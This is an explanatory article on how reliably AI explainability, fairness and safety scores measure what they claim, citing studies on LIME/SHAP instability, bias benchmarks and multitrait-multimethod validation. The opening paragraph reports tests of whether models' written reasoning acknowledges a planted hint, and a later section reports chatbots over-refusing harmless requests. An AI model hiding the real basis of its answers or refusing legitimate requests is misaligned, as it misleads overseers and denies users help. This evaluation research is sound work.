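Evaluators also score the faithfulness of the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. A common test plants a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the evaluator checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three ways of checking to the same 10,276 switched answers from 12 models. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge whatever the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. A separate language model, which looked for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer and not just a passing mention, gave 69.7%. The gap was widest for hints that invite the model to agree with somebody,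 where the rate was 97.3% by the panel method and 53.9% by the stricter judge. The model that ranked first by the panel method ranked seventh by the stricter one. Young concludes that published rates from different classifiers can't be meaningfully compared. The cause is much the same as with "guarantor", since mentioning a hint is different from relying on it. The test also works only where someone has planted a hint, as *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) notes. Other tests, described in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), insert mistakes into the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

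## Testing whether a score repeats

Once someone has chosen a formula, the next check is to calculate the score twice. Suppose the vendor measures the imaginary bank's loan model on Monday and gets an explainability score of 0.78, then repeats the measurement with the same applicants on Tuesday and gets 0.51. Since the model didn't change, the risk officer can't treat either score as a fact about it.

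Psychologists treat a score as the sum of a stable part and random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the stable part. If the errors are unrelated to an outcome, the score's correlation with that outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. For example, a score with a reliability of .25 can't correlate above .50 with the outcome, even if its stable part predicts the outcome perfectly.

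High reliability doesn't guarantee that a score measures what it is supposed to. A dashboard that scored vendors by the number of letters in their names would give the same results every day. Software can also look more reliable than it is. Programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and a vendor who always uses the same seed will get the same score every time, which hides the random error without reducing it.

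### The margin of error of an impact ratio

The bank's impact ratio of 0.84, from approval rates of 42% for younger applicants and 50% for older ones, is exact as a record of past decisions. But the risk officer wants to know how the model will treat future applicants, and for that purpose the past ones are only a sample. If there were 100 in each group, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is:

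√[(1 − 0.42)/(100 × 0.42) + (1 − 0.50)/(100 × 0.50)] = 0.154

The 95% interval for the ratio is about 0.62 to 1.14, calculated by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the logarithm of 0.84 and converting back. The calculation uses logarithms because a ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so its errors are lopsided. The model's approval rate for younger applicants could therefore be anywhere from less than two-thirds of the rate for older ones to about 14% higher, and these data aren't enough to tell whether the model meets the 0.80 threshold.

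| Applicants in each group | 95% interval around 0.84 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 to 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 to 0.87 |

The bank would need about 3,850 applicants in each group for the whole interval to lie above 0.80. With only 100 per group, even a model that gave everyone the same 46% chance of approval would produce a ratio below 0.80 about 7% of the time. That would rise to about 15% if the dashboard always divided the lower approval rate by the higher one.

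*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes a fairness gap as "a random variable, not a fixed quantity", and cites research in which ordinary sampling fluctuation reversed conclusions about fairness. It also points out that most methods for calculating this uncertainty don't help an auditor decide whether to fix the model, monitor it, collect more data or do nothing.

Even with an interval, the bank still has to decide whether to release the model. If it releases a model only when the whole interval lies above 0.80, then with 100 applicants per group it would block a model that approved 46% of both groups. If it sends a model back only when the whole interval lies below 0.80, it would let through a model that approved 28% of younger applicants and 50% of older ones. With so few applicants, the sensible decision is usually to collect more data, but a dashboard that shows only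 0.84 doesn't show that more data is needed.

Many fairness scores have no simple formula for their error, so analysts use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample from their records, allowing the same person to appear more than once, recalculate the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of vendor-controlled early warning systems, reports 216 such intervals, each based on 5,000 samples. It singles out people of unknown gender because the test data included only 42 of them.

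*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap works badly for very small groups. If a bank approved all ten applicants from some group, every bootstrap sample will also show 100% approval, and the interval will have no width. The intervals in *Fairness Theatre* also hold each trained model fixed, so they don't cover how much the scores would change if someone retrained the model.

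### Asking a language model the same thing in different ways

Scores on tests of stereotyping in language models also vary with how the tester presents the question. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models two established tests. BBQ is the benchmark of stereotyped answers, and Difference-Awareness checks whether a model recognises when it should treat groups differently. The team presented the answer options in 11 formats, such as letters, numbers or bullets, and asked for the answer either before or after the reasons. This produced 22 versions of each test without changing the question about fairness. They ran each version five times.

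For each model and category of question, the study calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the version and how much came from the model answering differently on repeated runs. The median share due to the version was 55% and 61% for the two BBQ scores, and 90% and 85% for the two Difference-Awareness scores. If the version made no difference, chance would produce a share of about 19%.

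Each of these percentages describes the variation within a single model's scores in a single category, so they don't show that wording matters more than the choice of model. Even a large percentage may matter little if the scores barely vary. For example, on BBQ questions about gender identity that contained enough information to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.116 and 0.136 in all 22 versions, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 is fairest.

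Other scores moved much more. GLM 4.7 Flash's score for physical appearance went from 0.122 in one version to −0.002 in another, so the model looked clearly biased in the first and hardly biased in the second. Tang and colleagues describe this as a 57-fold difference and a change in direction. That is arithmetically true but exaggerates the change, because the smaller score is almost zero.

On one part of Difference-Awareness, where scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is better, GPT-5.5 scored from 0.26 to 0.55 depending on the version of the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0.34 to 0.58. If each vendor chose its own version, a manager comparing the two models could find either one well ahead.

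The team also ranked the models under each version and found that they "routinely traverse the full range of rankings". This is less alarming in categories where the models' scores are close together. For BBQ questions about sexual orientation that didn't contain enough information to answer, 12 of the 13 models scored within 0.06 of zero in every version, so a model could move from first to last without changing its behaviour much.

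In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) separated the effect of wording from the randomness of the models. They asked eight models whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotyped statements, using five wordings of the same question. In 17.1% of the 1,600 pairs of model and statement, at least one of the five wordings produced a different answer. But models sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same, and five attempts give them more chances to do so than two or three.

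For a fairer comparison, the team took 320 of the pairs and used three attempts in each condition. 10.5% of the pairs changed when the question was worded three different ways, compared with 6.3% when the wording stayed the same. The difference is about 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 7.5. So wording has an effect of its own, but much of the change that seemed to come from rewording also occurred without it.

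Rewording moved each model's overall score by between 5 and 14 percentage points but mostly didn't change the ranking. Under four of the five questions, at most one of the 28 pairs of models swapped places relative to the combined ranking, and under the fifth, four pairs did. When Gan and colleagues turned the same statements into four styles of test, nine of the 28 pairs swapped at least once, and only one of the nine swaps depended on differences of less than a point. The two studies suggest that the form of the test affects comparisons between models more than the phrasing of the question does.

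Gan and colleagues also tested a way to reduce this error without collecting more responses. They estimated each model's average score over 360 wordings from 200 responses. When all 200 came from a single wording, the estimate was off by 10.6 points on average. When they drew the 200 at random from the whole collection of wordings and statements, the error fell to 1.9 points. The team had written the wordings themselves, so the small error shows that the random sample covered their collection well, but not necessarily what customers type.

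### Random draws in the explanation software

LIME samples at random, so its explanation can change from one run to the next. *Regional Explanations* (2026) counts this among the method's main limitations and cites five earlier studies of LIME's weaknesses. The effect is sometimes modest. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images. Their rankings of the ten most important image regions had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings.

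Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the same noise on census data. He trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then explained its predictions for 120 people several times, changing only the random seed. The share of credit given to age varied about five times as much between runs with LIME as with SHAP. The comparison isn't quite even, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and different reference data.

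SHAP can be unstable too. To work out what an input contributes, it fills in the other inputs with values from a sample of past applicants, called the background. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues kept the trained model fixed and drew five different backgrounds of 100 people. In one case from the German Credit dataset, a neural network refused an applicant with high confidence. One run's top reasons were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. Another run's were her savings, her current account and her credit history.

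That case was unusual for German Credit, where the same input ranked first in about 96% of the network's explanations. On a larger lending dataset called Give Me Some Credit, the leading input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs of the same kind of network. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this happens when several inputs have nearly equal credit, so a small error can reorder them. They also found that a common measure, the overall distance between two sets of credits, barely reflected this reordering, so a vendor who reported only that distance could truthfully call such explanations stable.

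Averaging reduces this kind of error. If the draws are independent, the average of 25 runs has a fifth of the random error of a single run. In one of the team's experiments, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 10 seconds per case. Twenty-five runs for one disputed refusal would take about four minutes, so a bank could easily do this. Doing the same for all 9,000 cases would take 25 days on that processor.

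One shortcut replaces the random background with a set of summary profiles made by grouping similar applicants. This makes the explanations much steadier, but shifts them away from those SHAP gives when it uses all of the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, with a decision tree, 89% of the explanations made this way had a markedly different top three from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for ordinary random backgrounds. Hwang and colleagues do not call this difference an error, because changing the background also changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

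### Training the model again

Retraining a model can also change the explanation. This happens most easily when two inputs carry much of the same information, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and the next may produce one that predicts just as well but relies on the ratio.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of inputs can get round this. They consider three properties:

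- a faithful ranking puts one input above another whenever the model gives it more credit
- a stable ranking is the same for every model that the training process might produce
- a complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of correlated inputs, training can produce one model that gives more credit to the first and another that gives more to the second. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. Suppose income and the debt ratio are such a pair, and a complete ranking puts income higher. If the ranking is stable, it puts income higher for both models. But one of the models gives more credit to the debt ratio, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. A stable ranking that puts the debt ratio higher isn't faithful to the other model, for the same reason.

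The condition is easy to meet, but the conclusion is only that one list can't accurately describe two models that work differently. Caraker and colleagues make the stronger claim that two training runs will disagree half the time about the order of two correlated inputs. This holds only if the inputs are equally important and the training process treats them alike. The problem disappears if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the process has a built-in bias toward one input.

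The instability also shrinks when one input matters more than the other. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.7, two inputs with equal effects swapped places in 53% of comparisons, but they stopped swapping once their effects differed by 0.2. For the same difference at a correlation of 0.9, the paper reports swaps in 48% of comparisons in one experiment and 0% in another, so it is unclear how large a difference is needed to prevent them. In a lending example, 28% of the reasons for refusal changed between models at a correlation of 0.9, and none did at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7. Swaps in about half of comparisons are therefore the worst case, but some instability seems to be common, since it appeared in 68% of 77 public datasets.

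Their remedy is to train about 25 models with different seeds and average the SHAP credits, a method they call DASH. On simulated data with correlated inputs, this cut the rate at which pairs swapped from between 16% and 19% to less than 4%. It has several costs:

- The bank has to train 25 models to explain one, although a version that starts with five and adds more only when needed would average about 12.
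- Equally important inputs come out tied, so the method gives up on a complete ranking.
- Some pairs settle slowly. Two inputs in a breast cancer dataset still swapped 29.8% of the time with 25 models, and stopped only with 50.
- The average doesn't describe the model that the bank actually uses.

The last drawback is the most serious for an overseer. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could use DASH to write refusal notices, which would list income and the debt ratio as joint reasons whatever the seed. But US rules require a notice to describe the factors the lender actually considered. If the model in service relied on income and hardly used the debt ratio, a notice based on the DASH average would be more stable but less accurate. The applicant wants to know about the model that refused her, even if another training run might have produced a different one.

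The same applies to audits. Caraker and colleagues warn that two auditors who examine versions of a model trained with different seeds could reach opposite conclusions about whether it relies on a stand-in for ethnicity, such as a postcode. Both could be right about the version they examined, so an audit is no longer valid once the bank retrains the model.

The share of instability that comes from retraining depends partly on the amount of data. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining usually changed SHAP's explanations more than resampling did on their two small datasets (392 and 988 records), but resampling changed them more on two datasets of about 45,000 records.

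### An unstated reference point

An explanation can repeat perfectly and still depend on a choice that its readers never see. In a Shapley calculation, that choice is the reference with which the case is compared. For example, a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁ × x₂, outputs 6 when x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 3. In the table, x₁ and x₂ start at their reference values and change to 2 and 3 one at a time.

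| | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the reference | 0 | 0 |
| Credit if x₁ changes first | x₁ gets 0, x₂ gets 6 | x₁ gets 0, x₂ gets 6 |
| Credit if x₂ changes first | x₁ gets 6, x₂ gets 0 | x₁ gets 3, x₂ gets 3 |
| Shapley values (the average) | x₁ gets 3, x₂ gets 3 | x₁ gets 1.5, x₂ gets 4.5 |

The inputs get equal credit with one reference, but x₂ gets three times as much with the other. The model, case and method are the same, and both sets of credits add up to 6. Neither calculation involves any randomness, so rerunning the software would not bring the two answers closer.

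Some data have a natural reference, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tables of facts about people rarely do, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median as the reference can fundamentally change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey argue that this dependence is a fault only when nobody declares the reference or someone presents the result as the one true attribution. In their view, attributions that use different references don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions about the model. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

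### Regrouping the inputs

Data engineers make other choices before the explanation software runs, often for reasons unrelated to explanation. Patel tested one of these, grouping ages into bands. He trained his income model, froze it, and then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of its band before giving the data to the model. He tried three, five and ten bands, either equally wide or with roughly equal numbers of people. With three bands of roughly equal numbers, everyone aged 44 to 90 became 67.

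Patel then compared the change in the credit given to age after rounding with the change from rerunning the software with a new seed and no rounding. LIME's median change exceeded its rerun change in only two of the six versions, both with three bands. SHAP's median change was 2.4 to 59 times its rerun change across all six. Without this comparison, a reader would have attributed all six of LIME's changes to the rounding.

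LIME comes with a fit statistic, R², which measures how well its simple weighted sum imitates the model near the case being explained. The median R² was 0.545 with exact ages and stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in every version, including those where the credit given to age clearly changed. A vendor who monitored only R² would have missed this. The fit was also fairly low, since the weighted sum accounted for only about half of the variation in the model's outputs.

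Two details make the result less worrying. The three most important inputs were usually the same before and after rounding, so someone who read only those would usually have seen no change. The model was also receiving different ages, so some of the change in SHAP's explanations may have been a correct response to the new input. Patel says his design can't separate correct changes from spurious ones. But the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, so a bank that checked only whether its decisions had stayed the same would have missed most of the changes in the explanations.

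### Perfect agreement about impossible cases

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a repeatable result that deserves little confidence. The study covered models that flag malicious network traffic, using four datasets and three types of model. In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME returned exactly the same top inputs on every run.

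However, standard LIME makes altered copies of a connection without regard to how networks work. A copy can have a minimum for some quantity that is larger than its maximum, or carry markers from a different protocol. The team built a version that draws its copies differently and repairs any that break such rules. In the same six combinations, the average overlap between runs fell from 1 to 0.575, so the perfect agreement had depended on how the software made its copies. For lists of five inputs, sharing four would give an overlap of 0.67 and sharing three would give 0.43.

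This doesn't prove that the new explanations are better, because the team changed both the sampling and the repair step, and the new sampling may be noisier. But the changes also reversed the sign of a faithfulness score in five of the 12 combinations. For the neural networks, LIME's average score fell from 0.28 to −0.07. A vendor using the standard settings could have reported a modestly positive score with perfectly repeatable explanations, while an auditor using realistic traffic would have reported a slightly negative score.

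The other methods that El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested, including SHAP, gave the same results every time under both setups because each did a fixed calculation. Hwang and colleagues got varying results from SHAP because they drew a new background each time. SHAP's repeatability can therefore depend on using a fixed background, which may still be a poor choice of background.

### What to average and what to declare

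When deciding how to treat a source of variation, it helps to ask whether anyone could have a reason to prefer one setting to another. Nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another, so differences between seeds are error, and averaging is the right response. But a refused applicant has a reason to prefer being compared with someone who only just passed rather than with the bank's best customers. The reference is therefore a choice that the bank should state and defend.

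| What varies | How to treat it | What the dashboard should show |
|---|---|---|
| Which applicants happen to be in the data | Error, which more applicants would reduce and more reruns would not | An interval |
| Random draws in LIME or SHAP, or in a language model's answers | Error to average out | The average, the spread and the number of runs |
| Wording of a bias test | Error if the claim covers many ways of asking; a choice if the product always uses one prompt | The range of wordings, or the exact prompt |
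| Retraining | A real change if the claim is about the model in service; error if it is about the training process | The version of the model that someone scored |
| Reference point or background | A choice to declare | The reference and the reason for it |
| Grouping of inputs, and rules for altered copies | A choice to declare | The settings |

Averaging over a choice can produce a number that is of little use. In the multiplication example, averaging the two sets of Shapley values gives 2.25 and 3.75. These attributions are correct for comparing the case with an equal mixture of the two references, but few people would want that comparison.

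Averaging over applicants can also hide instability. If the bank's 0.78 is a mean over thousands of explanations, errors in individual explanations may largely cancel out, so the score could be 0.78 on every run even if many applicants got a different main reason each time. A complaints handler would therefore need to rerun the explanation for the applicant who appealed and check whether the main reason stayed the same.

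## Testing whether scores for the same property agree

A score that stays similar when the test is repeated may still measure the wrong property, so the next check is to compare it with other scores. Models that do badly on one test of bias should tend to do badly on others, and scores on bias tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other properties.

Suppose the imaginary bank wants a chatbot for customer service. It gives 100 candidates two multiple-choice tests, one for giving stereotyped answers and one for revealing private data. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.60. This could be because some chatbots are safer than others in general, or because some are just better at multiple-choice tests. A single correlation can't show which explanation is right.

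Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to find out. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and correlate every score with every other. The bank would therefore add a second test for each fault, in which the chatbots write their own replies and another language model grades them. The results might look like this, with each test's reliability in brackets:

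| | Stereotyping, multiple choice | Privacy, multiple choice | Stereotyping, written reply | Privacy, written reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
| Privacy, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Stereotyping, written reply | 0.25 | 0.00 | (0.85) | |
| Privacy, written reply | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table:

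- Scores for the same property in different formats should correlate well above zero.
- They should correlate more highly than scores that share neither property nor format.
- They should also correlate more highly than scores for different properties in the same format.
- The properties should show the same pattern of relations in every format.

The bank's correlation of 0.25 is above zero, although with fewer than about 60 chatbots it could easily be due to chance. It is also higher than the 0.00 for tests with nothing in common. But it is far below the 0.60 for tests that share only a format, so the scores fail the third requirement. Testing the fourth requires at least three properties, because two have only one relation between them.

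If the two faults are unrelated to each other, and so are the two formats, the table also shows that the fault accounts for 25% of the variance in each score across chatbots, the format for 60% and random error for the remaining 15%. A manager who picked the chatbot with the best multiple-choice score for stereotyping would therefore be selecting mostly for how well it handles multiple-choice questions. Campbell and Fiske warn that zeros in such a table can mislead, because a negative relation between the properties could cancel out a positive one between the methods.

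The same thing happens with people. In one study that Campbell and Fiske describe, researchers measured attitudes to fathers and bosses in two ways, through interviews and by having people choose descriptive traits from a checklist. In the interviews, the two attitudes correlated at .64, which looks like good evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interview scores for attitudes to bosses correlated at −.10 with the checklist scores for the same attitudes, and at only .08 with the checklist scores for attitudes to fathers. The general attitude had appeared only because both attitudes were measured by interview.

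### Allowing for random error

Two tests of the same property can also correlate weakly because each contains random error. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two bias tests correlate at 0.42 and have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the corrected figure is:

0.42 / √(0.7 × 0.6) = 0.65

This correction estimates how closely the stable parts of the two scores are related. For the bank's chatbots, it raises the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29, so random error explains little of the disagreement between formats.

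The correction also magnifies the uncertainty in the original figure. If the 0.42 came from 50 models, its 95% interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.63. After correction, the interval would run from 0.25 to 0.96, so the relation could be weak or almost perfect. The correction removes only random error. A chatbot's skill at multiple choice is stable, so it counts towards reliability even though it has nothing to do with bias.

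Psychologists still use Campbell and Fiske's approach. Marsh et al. extended it with latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates after separating out measurement error.

### Agreement among bias tests

The largest application of this approach to AI is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), in which Desai, Truong and colleagues collected scores for 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen benchmarks covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety concerns such as bias, privacy and refusing harmful requests. The team dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the middling ones, and four that seemed to reward models mainly for following the answer format, leaving 48.

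Nobody has validated a bias benchmark well enough to judge the others by it, so comparing two might only mean comparing two bad tests. The team therefore grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured. It calculated how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models, then compared the agreement between benchmarks in the same group with the agreement between benchmarks in different groups.

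Capability benchmarks in the same group agreed consistently, but benchmarks for bias, refusal and recognising unsafe content did not. Many correlations within these groups were close to zero or negative. A manager who ranked chatbots on one bias benchmark could therefore get an unrelated or even partly reversed order from another.

The answers to individual questions gave a similar result. The team tested whether one hidden ability per model could predict its results on two benchmarks as well as a separate ability for each benchmark could. It measured accuracy as the chance that the predictions would rank a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. When both benchmarks came from the same group, using separate abilities raised that chance by 1.2 percentage points for capability benchmarks and 3.2 points for safety benchmarks. Both gains are small, but the larger one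 for safety suggests that safety benchmarks with the same label have less in common than capability benchmarks do.

### Whether format matters more than the property

Some bias benchmarks report separate results for race and gender, so they can be compared in a table like the bank's. For example, BBQ, the benchmark of stereotyped answers, and DecodingTrust both report gender results. If both measure gender bias, their gender results should agree with each other more closely than BBQ's gender results agree with its race results. Desai and colleagues found the opposite pattern across the benchmarks they compared.

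Part of this may be because gender and racial bias really are correlated across models, since a developer who trains a model to avoid gender stereotypes probably trains it to avoid racial ones too. But that would not explain why different tests of gender bias agree so poorly.

The team also looked at reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and estimated how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. Format had a coefficient of 0.275 and concept 0.138, so format was about twice as strong a predictor. When the team grouped formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058, so sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

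This last result is weaker than it looks, because format and concept overlap heavily in these data. Language models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning benchmarks, so a regression can't do much to separate the effect of format from that of concept. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, produced rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of the other refusal tests. This suggests that format has a strong effect, but it is only one test, and the comparison of race and gender is better evidence.

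### A bias score that follows reasoning

Desai and colleagues then checked whether particular benchmarks were mislabeled. BBQ produces an accuracy score and a bias score. Developers report the accuracy score more often, and it is frequently the only bias result they publish when they release a model. Ignoring signs, the accuracy score's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were on average 0.15 higher than its correlations with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

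The questions help explain this. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that assumes men are stronger will choose John, but so might a model that reads carelessly. A model that reasons better will therefore score better, even if it is no less inclined to stereotype people.

In DecodingTrust's fairness test, models are given a list of facts about a person, including race, gender, age and education, and predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. A model scores lower if it predicts high incomes more often for one group than for another. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may show larger gaps and so look less fair. The test's correlations with knowledge benchmarks were 0.14 higher than those with other bias benchmarks, again ignoring signs, and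 models that scored higher on the knowledge benchmarks tended to do worse on this test.

Campbell and Fiske describe a precedent, R. L. Thorndike's 1936 study of a "social intelligence" test. Three of the test's parts, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but each correlated at .31 to .48 with the most similar part of an ordinary intelligence test. These results gave little reason to think the social test measured a separate kind of intelligence.

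The case for labelling BBQ a "reasoning" benchmark is good but not conclusive. Bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that almost any other group of benchmarks might have matched BBQ better. More capable models also tend to do better on many tests, so BBQ accuracy might reflect general ability rather than reasoning in particular. In either case, if a vendor's BBQ accuracy rises after an upgrade, a bank should not assume that the new model is less biased.

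### Refusal and over-refusal

The method can also show that two scores should have separate names. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless requests that may sound harmful, such as how to kill weeds. Researchers introduced over-refusal benchmarks because a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark.

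Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to have lower over-refusal scores, where higher is better on both. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, predictions improved by 6.2 percentage points when the two benchmarks were given separate abilities instead of a shared one. This was the largest gain for any combination of groups, compared with 2.1 points for two refusal benchmarks and 1.0 for two over-refusal benchmarks. A single ability was therefore mostly enough for two benchmarks of the same kind, but not for one of each.

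However, a single tendency to refuse might explain both scores by raising one and lowering the other. The team's one-ability model can't represent an inverse relationship unless someone reverses one of the scores first, so the 6.2 points may not rule this out. There is better evidence that over-refusal tests don't just measure capability. OR-Bench, one such test, had correlations with other over-refusal tests that were 0.52 to 0.62 higher than its correlations with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

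An overseer needs both scores even if one tendency explains most of the difference between models. Suppose one chatbot refuses 90% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and another refuses 85% and 5%. The first looks better if the overseer checks only harmful requests, but it would turn away eight times as many legitimate customers.

### General ability and many-sided concepts

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore present general capability gains as progress in safety. They added that a low correlation with capabilities does not by itself make a safety benchmark good.

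Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between groups do not account for general ability, which can make otherwise unrelated tests appear to agree. If two tests each correlate at 0.7 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The team suggests removing the main pattern that all the benchmarks share and then comparing what is left.

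Removing the effect of model size may require some care. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the "capabilities" analysts extract from benchmark scores are often proxies for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and allowed for measurement error. On a large public set of results, this removed a dominant factor that had appeared to represent size.

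Desai and colleagues found reasoning and knowledge tests hard to tell apart, and general ability could easily account for much of the agreement between them. It is less likely to explain the weak agreement among bias tests, since a shared influence usually makes scores more alike.

The correlations also depend on which models a study includes. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when the people in a study differ little on the property being measured. The open models in Desai and colleagues' study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A manager choosing among five leading models would compare a much narrower range, so the correlations might be different. The findings did hold both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

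Desai and colleagues' other main caveat is that bias may have several sides, in which case weak correlations would reflect the nature of bias rather than bad tests. They cite the Apgar score for newborns, a formative score that combines five signs which need not correlate. Their own labels were also broad, because many developers had described their benchmarks vaguely. One test labelled "bias" might measure stereotyped answers and another unequal predictions of income, and there is no strong reason to expect the same models to do well on both.

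### Agreement among explanation scores

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues had already applied psychologists' methods to explanation scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a model's classification of an image. They used one neural network and 10,000 small photographs of things like frogs and trucks, and produced maps for each photograph with four explanation methods, including a version of SHAP. For comparison, they added an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the model.

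They scored the maps in three ways:

- replacing the most important pixels first and measuring the average fall in the model's confidence, where a large fall is good
- replacing the least important pixels first, where a small fall is good
- replacing one pixel at a time and checking whether pixels with more credit caused bigger falls, where a high correlation is good

If all three scores measured faithfulness, they should have agreed about which maps were good. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the five kinds of map:

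| Scores compared | Expected if both measure faithfulness | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first, using average or random colours as replacements | Positive | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| One at a time, and most important first | Positive | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| One at a time, and least important first | Negative | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Most important first, and least important first | Negative | 0.11 to 0.77 |

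The scores agreed reasonably well only when the formula stayed the same and the replacement colours changed. In the last row, the correlations have the wrong sign. A large fall in the model's confidence is good on one score and bad on the other, so these correlations mean that maps that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A likely reason is that the model loses confidence in some photographs whichever pixels change, which raises both numbers. That would be a method effect, because it depends on the photograph and the deletion procedure rather than the quality of the map.

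The two deletion scores also ranked the explanation methods in opposite orders. The edge detector was among the best when the least important pixels were removed first, although it does not use the model. It assigns little importance to large areas of flat colour, and replacing those areas with an average colour removes little information from the picture.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each score ranked the methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. On a scale where 1 means the same order every time and 0 means a random order, the highest result was 0.48. People often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The 0.48 fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which consistently ranked low on that score. This inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean the scores are flawed, since one method might work better on frogs and another on trucks. But a good average score would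 then be a poor guide to the quality of the explanation for a particular photograph.

The team stressed that a study of one model and one task shows only that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. It recommended that others run the same checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted the checks for a new set of scores.

### Disagreement between the explanations themselves

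Reliable scores would be useful because explanation methods often contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% had encountered such contradictions in their daily work. Their study covered six methods and four tasks, and Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues hoped that better metrics would help people choose between conflicting explanations.

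*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it, and treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers can control. When developers have trained a model this way, agreement between methods is much weaker evidence that an explanation can be trusted than it would be if nobody had trained for it.

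### Better agreement in a larger study

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between scores than Tomsett and colleagues had. It applied 13 explanation methods to four models that process documents such as forms and receipts, across eight datasets. It scored the results with 17 metrics and checked whether the metrics ranked the methods in similar orders.

Five of the faithfulness metrics, including sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and the area over the perturbation curve, correlated strongly with one another. Another, Sensitivity-N, correlated with other faithfulness metrics at about 0.5 to 0.65. Three measures of how simple an explanation is correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.66, but a fourth correlated weakly with two of them and not with the third.

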